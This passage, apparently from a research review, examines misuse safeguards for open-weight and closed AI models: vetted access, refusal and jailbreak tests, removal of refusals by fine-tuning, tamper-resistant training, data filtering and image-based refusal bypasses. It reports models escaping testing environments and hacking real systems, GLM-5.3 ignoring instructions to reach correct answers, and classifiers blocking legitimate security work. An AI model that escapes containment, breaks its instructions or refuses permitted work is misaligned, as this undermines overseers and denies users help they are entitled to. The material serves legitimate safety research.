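- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences. It allows up to 75 users and asks for evidence such as professional certifications or past test reports.
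- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. It allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant in collaboration with the US government.

Members get the same models with fewer blocks on permitted work. In return, they accept identity checks, security rules and, with some exemptions, storage of their data. The program therefore relies more on knowing who users are and monitoring what they do. Anthropic still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

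This gives the provider a lot of say over other people's security. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says the two companies now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic says it may turn down an organisation for reasons that include the legal environment it works in and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. These reasons are defensible, but a legitimate defender could be refused for circumstances it can't change. Z.ai's vetting had no such lasting effect because it ended when Z.ai released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* therefore calls Z.ai's guardrails temporary and those of OpenAI and Anthropic permanent.

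### Hosted fine-tuning

People often want the weights so they can adapt the model. The hospital might want one that sorts reports of software flaws in its own format, and ordinary API access may not be enough for that. With hosted fine-tuning, the hospital sends its training examples to the provider and gets a customised model without holding the weights.

Thinking Machines argues that Tinker, its paid training service, captures most of the benefits of openness. Customers can bring their own data and training loops and choose the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors during training. Fine-tuning is useful to security teams. The winners of the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws.

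The company concedes that fine-tuning allows more serious misuse than ordinary API access does. For example, a customer could try to train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When the provider hosts the fine-tuning, it has the training examples and the altered model on its own machines, so it can inspect them and keep running classifiers alongside the model. This helps only if the provider actually does so and the weights are not available elsewhere. Anyone whom Thinking Machines removes from Tinker can still download Inkling and fine-tune it on other machines.

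### The limits of closed control

Keeping the weights private makes all these controls possible, but the developer still has to put them in place. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an interest in presenting careful developers as the answer, but his statement also implies that a careless closed developer offers little protection.

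Even a developer that invests heavily in filters can find them inadequate. In the same essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). A developer can hold a model back in this way only while its weights are private. But Anthropic set the standard, compared its own classifiers against it and chose to act on the result, and a competitor with worse filters could have released its model anyway.

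Filters also hinder people doing legitimate security work. When AppSec Santa asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help analyse malware that targeted Claude Code itself, a classifier blocked the request. Axios reports that guardrails on the leading closed US models also hindered Hugging Face's investigation of a breach involving OpenAI's models, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

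Monitoring also exposes honest users' confidential information to the provider. A provider that checks requests for signs of an attack can also read a security team's list of unrepaired flaws, which an attacker would like to steal. Anthropic exempts some organisations from its storage rule and plans to let eligible customers keep the records in cloud storage they control. A model downloaded to a hospital's own machines avoids the problem because its requests never go to the developer.

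Finally, most of these controls are aimed at customers. Account checks and bans, for example, do not help when the developer itself is running the model. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, in some cases hacking into real systems while pursuing a task.

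## How well do released models refuse harmful requests?

A downloaded model comes with only the safeguards built into its weights, usually refusal training, so the quality of that training matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. In 2026 several organisations tested the strongest Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and most found that the models would carry out offensive cyber work when asked. Some of the results seem to contradict each other, mainly because the testers measured different things.

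### Three ways a refusal can fail

A model may always comply with some kinds of harmful requests because its training didn't cover them. It may refuse at first but comply once the user rewords the request (a jailbreak). Or it may refuse reliably until someone alters the weights and removes the refusals.

A report that a model "complied" doesn't show whether its training left a gap in what it refuses, someone used a jailbreak, or someone retrained it. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because better training can fill a gap and may make jailbreaks harder, but it does much less against a person who can retrain the model afterwards.

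### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive-cyber tasks and on dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark on it.

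CAISI, the US government's testing centre, got a more mixed result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 single requests that clearly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, on subjects such as sabotage and evading security software. CAISI then tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on each model and kept whichever worked best. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreak tended to reduce the relevant detail in its responses.

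The second cyber test used 10 tasks from ExploitBench, in which a model acts as an agent to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI counted how many messages, up to 300, each model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it, and GLM-5.2 never refused.

GLM-5.2 usually refuses questions with an explicit criminal purpose, but it will do closely related technical work when the request is not openly malicious. This probably also explains SaferAI's result, if SaferAI presented its tasks as ordinary technical work. On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2's main weakness therefore seems to be that it accepts such requests, rather than that users can easily talk it out of a refusal.

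In CAISI's test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a wrong answer could score as high as a correct one.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July, shortly before Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights. They report that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, while GLM-5.2 averaged step 11. The network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company should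 be harder to attack.

The institutes gave no refusal rate for Kimi K3 and described no jailbreak test. Their result shows that the model will do this kind of work when asked, but not whether it refuses requests with an openly criminal purpose, as GLM-5.2 does.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks, but the published weights did not do well in later tests.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran the official release of GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once each (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular called this its strongest result for an open-weight model.

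Anthropic tested whether attackers could get round GLM-5.3's refusals. Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and that the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. The attacks presumably relied on inputs to the model rather than changes to its weights, since the team also tried them on Claude. If Irregular and Anthropic are both right, GLM-5.3 doesn't refuse some offensive work at all, and the refusals it does make are easy to get round.

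Two government bodies measured GLM-5.3's ability to build cyberattacks. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and, as Fasano and colleagues quote it, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own on 30 October. According to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the institute gave the model one attempt at each of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and the model averaged 8.34 points out of 16. CAISI reported about 9.8, but counted the best of three attempts.

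These scores measure ability, but they also give some evidence about refusals, because ExploitBench runs the code a model submits and checks what it does. A model that refuses a task earns no points for it. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the benchmark's highest level of attack in eight tasks, and GLM-5.2 in none. The full run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 a task. The flaws were already public, and the engine ran without the other protections of a real browser, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could break into an up-to-date copy of Chrome.

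In the Japanese institute's first test, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, below the older GLM-5.2, and submitted nothing for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute then changed three settings that control how the surrounding software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model at each step. The score rose to 8.34. Someone who had seen only the first score could easily have concluded that GLM-5.3 was safe, when the software around it was set up badly.

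Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 can ignore written instructions, a safeguard that deployers often add themselves. Irregular told the model not to output code reproduced from memory, but the model repeatedly did so to reach correct answers. Copying code is mostly harmless, but a hospital that tells the model to stay out of patient records also relies on it to follow instructions when breaking them would help finish the task.

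### The safety gap

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact and describes the results as a lower bound, since they cover only what people can get from the model by prompting. Testers have to remove the refusals and measure again to estimate how much more an attacker with the weights could get.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published software for measuring a model's safety gap. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between the model with its safeguards removed and the model as released. They define effective dangerous capability as the model's capacity to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests.

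Measuring this directly would require a collection of dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be dangerous to publish. The team multiplied two simpler measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. The individual questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, as judged by another language model. The biology set has 283 such requests.

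Researchers removed the safeguards from five of Meta's Llama 3 models, which had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. As released, most of the models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. Afterward, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy hardly changed. Refusal training had stopped the models from sharing their knowledge but had not removed it.

The gap grows with model size because larger models are more accurate. Accuracy in biology rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. As an illustration, if removing the safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The team found the same pattern in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

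With their safeguards in place, nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05, whatever their size, though one 70-billion-parameter model complied more often and scored higher. A developer that tested only the version it planned to release would have missed the increase. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Thinking Machines Lab later did so with Inkling. Such tests become more important as open models improve, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds recent open models only four to seven months behind closed ones.

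The measure is rough. A model may be less accurate on the dangerous requests than on the quiz questions, and multiplying the two figures would then overstate the danger. The study covers only two model families, both much older than GLM-5.3 and with fairly ordinary refusal training. Because accuracy can't go above 100%, the score can't rise much above that of the largest Llama model, even if later models are far more dangerous in practice.

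A small gap isn't necessarily good news either. It could mean that the safeguards are hard to remove, that the model knows little, or that the model had no working safeguards to remove. For example, removing GLM-5.2's refusals would change almost nothing on the tasks it never refused.

Removing a model's safeguards sometimes makes its answers to harmless questions worse. One of the two techniques in the study made the Llama models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, though larger models were less affected. The other technique barely affected quality, so the possible loss of quality doesn't offer much protection against attackers.

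### Losing refusals by accident

People can also weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the new training data is harmless. If a hospital fine-tunes an open model on a few thousand reports of software flaws to sort them, the training rewards the model only for answering. The weights that produced refusals can shift along with the rest, and the hospital may not notice because the model now sorts reports well.

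Dombrowski and colleagues treat this as a separate threat from deliberate removal, and their software includes sets of 50 and 1,000 harmless training examples for testing it. They worry that the hospital might publish its version or offer it through an API, and that someone who couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves could then use a model without them.

A deployer that fine-tunes its own copy of a model has to repeat the refusal tests, because the developer's published scores were measured on the original weights and may not hold for the new ones.

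### Are the comparisons with closed models fair?

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains if customers or governments see GLM-5.3 as dangerous. Its staff also chose the attacks, and Anthropic built the defences that withstood them, which is a good reason to be cautious about Claude's perfect record. The finding that GLM-5.3 readily does offensive work has better support, because Irregular independently reached a similar result. CAISI is part of a government that is competing with China over AI, but it reported GLM-5.2's strengths as well as its weaknesses.

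The tests also compared the open models with quite different versions of closed ones:

| Tester | Open model | Result | Comparison with closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Refused no cyber or biology tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 refused too often to finish the cyber benchmark |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of 10 exploit tasks | Public versions, with filters on |
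| UK AISI / CAISI | Kimi K3 | Safeguards did not stop offensive work | Filters off, so the comparison covers ability only |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Attacks bypassed safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests | Claude with safeguards on; no attack succeeded |
| Irregular | GLM-5.3 | Refused none of 13 scenarios | Earlier results for closed models, on ability only |

Testing Claude with its filters on is a reasonable way to compare what an attacker can get from each model, because the public can use Claude only with its filters, while an attacker can run GLM-5.3 without any. This comparison is a poor way to find out which company is better at training a model to refuse.

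CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 contains some evidence on that second question. To measure ability, CAISI ran three closed models with their external filters off but their refusal training still active. On the full ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1%, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Models that refused most of the tasks could hardly have scored so well. Much of the protection on closed services therefore seems to come from the filters, at least for this kind of work, and Z.ai's refusal training may not be much worse than its rivals'. But a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 comes without filters, so it lacks that protection.

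The results also don't cover every way of using an open model. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no added filters, and it warns that tests of Z.ai's hosted service might give different results. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web, and did not answer TechCrunch's questions.

Claude is also not typical of closed models. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each of which works on many different requests, in two other closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

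A test that counts only refusals would give the best score to a model that refused everything. Claude refused to help SaferAI with legitimate safety research. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had the same problem while fighting off an attack and used GLM-5.2 instead. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped that attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

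A fairer test would include legitimate requests and report how often the model wrongly refused them, as well as how often it wrongly complied. CAISI partly addressed this by writing cyber requests with an openly malicious purpose, which a model can refuse without hindering defenders. The exploit tasks are harder to judge because a security tester and an attacker may send identical requests.

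## Can safeguards be built to survive modification?

In the safety-gap tests, removing the refusals from Meta's Llama models left their knowledge almost intact. A developer that wants to publish weights can make refusals harder to remove, or make sure the model has little dangerous knowledge.

Neither approach is permanent, because with enough data and computing power, people can train almost any ability into a model. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by the training steps, data and computing that an adversary needs to restore an ability the developer removed. In each training step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training software adjusts the weights once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that the most anyone can hope for is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".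 Tamper resistance also has an upper limit, because nobody would use more resources to restore an ability than to train a similar model from scratch.

### Refusing and not knowing

Two models may both fail to answer a specialist question about a virus, one because it learned the answer during pretraining but was later trained to decline, and the other because its training data lacked the relevant papers. A user might not notice the difference, but it matters to an adversary who has the weights. A few steps of fine-tuning may be enough to make the first model answer, because it still holds the knowledge. The adversary would have to teach the second model the subject, which requires finding suitable material and paying for the training.

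In unlearning, a developer trains a finished model further, aiming to erase what it learned about one subject and keep the rest. A common method, RMU, pushes the numbers the model computes internally for dangerous text towards random values, and keeps those for other text close to what they were. The model then does badly on tests of the dangerous subject.

A low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone, because the model may still hold it in a form the test doesn't detect. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests checking this by fine-tuning the model on unrelated data. If the knowledge comes back, the model probably still had it.

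### Training a model against the attack

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last by rehearsing the attack during training. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that has already gone through unlearning. The training software simulates an adversary who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, then measures how confidently the attacked version predicts dangerous text. It adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the process 750 times. Each adjustment tries to reduce this sum:

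a × (confidence on dangerous text after the simulated attack) + b × (damage to ordinary abilities)

The numbers a and b set the balance between safety and usefulness. For biology, the team used 4 and 1.

The researchers applied TAR to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and attacked it in up to 26 ways, mostly with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

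| Subject removed | Original model | After TAR | After TAR and attacks (average) | Other subjects, before and after TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

RMU did much worse than TAR under the same attacks, and its biology score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR lowered the model's scores in other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, which few developers would accept. It also did little to protect refusals, since jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model.

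TAR performed poorly in a re-test that Qi and colleagues first circulated in 2024. Using the published weights and code, they ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. In each attack's most successful run, biology accuracy rose above 60%, close to the original model's. Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. The knowledge TAR was meant to remove also largely returned after fine-tuning on unrelated data.

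RepNoise, another method that pushes harmful content towards random values inside the model, showed similar problems when it was re-tested. Its developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. In the re-test, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to bring back much of the model's harmful behaviour.

The original TAR results relied on averages, which can make a defence look stronger than it is because an adversary can try 26 attacks and keep the one that works. Qi and colleagues quote an early version of the TAR paper as claiming resistance to 5,000 steps, but the current version claims resistance to hundreds.

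Later work has mostly supported the critics. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while reducing general ability by no more than 10%. Citing an earlier review, Hossain and colleagues note that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred at most.

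Newer methods may at least be more predictable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a method called BECON across three random seeds. Under one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness scores were 9.6, 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON's stayed between 32.9 and 34.3. The averages were almost the same, but a developer who had run only the first seed would have thought RepNoise far better.

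### Removing the knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on dual-use biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The researchers were mainly from EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute.

Checking hundreds of millions of documents with a large language model would take a lot of computing, so the team built a two-stage filter. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the dangerous topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. A hospital's hygiene guide might mention pathogens several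 times and still pass this second check. The classifier needed about 0.83% as much computing as training the model.

The team filtered the first 500 billion tokens more strictly, dropping every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of documents. It compared the blocklist with the two-stage filter only on the last 50 billion tokens, a mix with more specialised and instructional text. There, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents and the two-stage filter removed about 5%.

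Each model had 6.9 billion parameters. The team tested them on the biology questions from WMDP, a public benchmark of expert knowledge related to weapons that Tamirisa and colleagues had also used. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also created a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

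The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the dangerous topics. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful text. Before fine-tuning, the two approaches worked about equally well, though circuit breaking was slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged. The filtered models therefore passed the check that TAR had failed, which is good evidence that the knowledge was absent rather than suppressed.

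Filtering caused no measurable loss in general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. However, the models tested were weak. They were trained on about an eightieth as many tokens as Inkling and were not trained to hold a conversation. A stronger model might lose abilities that these tests couldn't detect.

The team also tried adding false information about the dangerous topics to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to retrain. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect the false text still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

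### What would it cost to undo?

The ten-thousand-step attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on biological risk, estimates the cost at about $200.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap but think good training data would be the real obstacle. They note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. That figure overstates an adversary's costs because it includes writing the test questions, and they suggest the data alone would cost tens of thousands of dollars. However, a dangerous dataset could be harder to assemble than a harmless research substitute. Once one person has restored the ability, they can publish the altered weights for everyone else to use for free.

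Costs also fall over time. The essay uses estimates that hardware gets 1.4 times cheaper each year for the same performance, and that better methods reduce the computing needed by a factor of three. Together these make the same result about 4.2 times cheaper each year. To stay beyond an adversary's budget for a given number of years, a safeguard must meet this condition:

cost to undo it today > budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

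To withstand a group with $10,000 for three years, a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to undo today if only hardware improves. With both kinds of progress, it must cost about $740,000, or 3,700 times the $200 estimate for Deep Ignorance. These figures are rough because the faster rate of progress may not continue and the $200 estimate is for a small model. They still suggest that filtering is better at delaying a determined group than at stopping one.

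### Does filtering work on larger models?

Anthropic published its own filtering experiment in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on related questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The company describes this as a 33% reduction because guessing would score 25%:

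(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Tests of general knowledge, coding and prose showed no significant loss. But the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than guessing, so there was little knowledge to remove. The team also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore what was removed.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. A classifier based on a larger model was the best at sorting Chen and colleagues' synthetic test documents. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained without any filter.

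In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. For example, if a news report about Syria mentions an outbreak of disease, their method can hide the medical words and keep the rest.

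Filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the figure was about one thirtieth. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after filtering as after RMU. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than unfiltered ones, although developers might worry that a model can't learn to refuse questions about a subject it doesn't know.

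The trend is less reassuring for tamper resistance. Rathi and Radford found that as models grew, restoring the filtered knowledge took fewer tokens relative to the amount of pretraining. RMU weakened faster, so filtering's advantage over it increased with model size.

Their largest model was also only about a quarter the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. There is little evidence from much larger models. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight family from OpenAI whose larger model has about 120 billion parameters. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filter, and note that developers rarely publish how much data they filtered out or how much computing power they used.

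### When the model can look things up

A model doesn't need to have learned a fact that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The model received only the question in the closed-book version, and also the abstract containing the answer in the open-book version. The filtered models did well on the open-book version, much like the unfiltered model.

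Tool use makes filtering training data less protective. An agent with a search tool can find a paper, read it and use it in the next step, even if the developer removed that paper from the training data. If the model has no search tool, a user can paste the paper into the prompt. General improvements in reading and reasoning make it easier for models to use the paper, and filtering is designed to preserve those abilities.

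O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person with the same search tool could read the paper directly. That seems right for a single fact in a clear source, but less convincing for a beginner who wouldn't understand the paper, or for a task that involves finding and combining material from fifty papers. Filtering should help most with knowledge that is hard to find, or that people need before they can know what to search for.

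Combining defences helps somewhat. Circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using dangerous information in the prompt, while filtering protected them better against fine-tuning. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood an adversary who fine-tuned the model and also supplied that information in the prompt.

The same weakness could be useful to a closed service. A provider could train a model without the sensitive material, then connect it to a database of that material for users it has checked. This resembles the vetted access that Anthropic offers security teams, but it would control both the information and whether the model will use it.

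### Cyber skills, images and sound

Filtering training data works best on precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It has not reliably prevented toxic language or made models less willing to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model can be rude or compliant without knowing any particular fact.

Harmful cyber skills are harder to separate from useful ones than specialist biology is. To exploit a flaw in a hospital's booking software, an attacker has to read code, understand how the program uses memory and work out why a test failed, and a programmer needs the same skills to repair it. A filter could remove write-ups of known attacks from the training data, but removing everything that teaches these skills would also make the model worse at programming. An agent that can run code can also learn from its failed attempts, even if it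 has never read about the attack.

The available results don't settle the matter. TAR lowered scores on cybersecurity questions, but these were multiple-choice and tested knowledge rather than the ability to build a working attack. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive and defensive security as an open problem, and Anthropic warns that it may be impossible to separate some dual-use abilities cleanly from general knowledge. Filtering therefore suits biology much better than the cyber abilities that worry testers of GLM-5.3.

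Developers already filter some images out of training data, such as sexual abuse material. But the fine-tuning experiments described above all used text, and O'Brien and colleagues call for tests on multimodal models. Casper and colleagues list filtering across languages and kinds of media as an unsolved problem. A text blocklist can't detect material in a diagram or recorded lecture, so a developer would need to transcribe the material or build another classifier for it. Otherwise, a model trained partly on audio, like Inkling, might learn from recorded lectures the same information that was filtered out of its training text.

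### Modular pretraining

Filtering removes knowledge from every copy of a model, including copies for people with good reasons to use that knowledge. A developer could train one version with virology and another without it, but each would need its own expensive training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to get both versions from a single run. The work was a collaboration between Anthropic and the technology company AE Studio.

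The method GRAM adds a small group of extra weights, called a module, to each layer for every sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, it uses both its general weights and the virology module to make predictions. The software then updates the module more often than the general weights, which it sometimes freezes. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can then delete.

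The team first tried this with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with separate modules for four story topics. It then trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text plus four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject. The deletion also held up well against fine-tuning on the removed material, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. With four modules, a developer can choose any of 16 combinations after a single training run, while ordinary filtering would require a separate run for each.

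GRAM also worked better than ordinary filtering when labels were incomplete. When the team removed the labels from half of the training data, ordinary filtering treated the unlabelled text as safe and let sensitive material through. GRAM kept all its modules active for unlabelled text, and much of the sensitive knowledge still collected in the right module. This could matter in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

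For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own service. People who downloaded the model would then have to train it on the missing subject, as with a filtered model. They could still supply the information in a prompt, since GRAM does not stop a model from using information in its prompt.

GRAM has worked in models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest of which is about one two-hundredth the size of Inkling. The gap between models with and without the virology module widened with size, but that gap is relative to a model of the same size trained on everything. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, so the cybersecurity result doesn't show whether a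 model without the cybersecurity module could still carry out an attack. They have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, and Anthropic has not used the method in any version of Claude.

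## What do image and audio inputs change?

Much refusal training uses typed requests. With a multimodal model, a user can also photograph a handwritten request, say it aloud, or type half of it and put the rest in a picture. The model may not refuse all of these versions, even if it reliably refuses the typed one.

### Why text refusals may not carry over

A model's layers receive a typed word and a photograph of the same word as different lists of numbers. The model may interpret the photographed word correctly, and so be able to answer, without producing the internal pattern that normally leads to a refusal.

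In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 10 open-weight models that accept images for neurons (single values computed inside the layers) that contribute to refusals. With typed requests, they found an average of 88 per model, less than 0.01% of the total, and switching them off cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points. The same search with harmful pictures found at most 9 neurons per model, and switching those off had no consistent effect.

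The researchers also paired the same neutral typed request, which asked for the steps of the activity shown, with different pictures. The models refused 10% to 93% of the time when the picture showed a harmful activity, and 61% to 100% of the time when it contained harmful words. They seem to react more to harmful language, even inside a picture, than to a harmful scene.

Extra safety training on text helps with other inputs, but not as much. In *Omni-SafetyBench*, Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained an open model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, this way. Harmful answers to written requests fell from 16% to 6%, while harmful answers to requests that used an image fell only from 62% to 40%. Training on images and text together reduced the image figure to 14%, but the model still gave harmful answers to 25% of requests that combined an image, speech and text.

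A picture can also affect refusals when it shows nothing at all. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sound risky. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 set-ups. For each, they calculated how readily the model refuses:

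refusal threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and F is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. A lower threshold means the model refuses more. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised H from 90.1% to 96.8% and F from 40.0% to 74.1%, so the threshold fell from about −0.52 to −1.25. The image made 10 of the 22 set-ups stricter and 7 looser. With the image, one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%.

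Zhang and colleagues say this disproves Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends mainly on the text, but the two results can be reconciled. Li and colleagues used plainly harmful requests, which most of the models refused at least about 90% of the time, so an image had little room to raise the rate. The wording probably decides most clear cases, while an image changes how cautious the model is about the rest. Either way, a refusal rate measured on text alone may be wrong for the same model once users can attach pictures.

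### Refusal rates across text, images and sound

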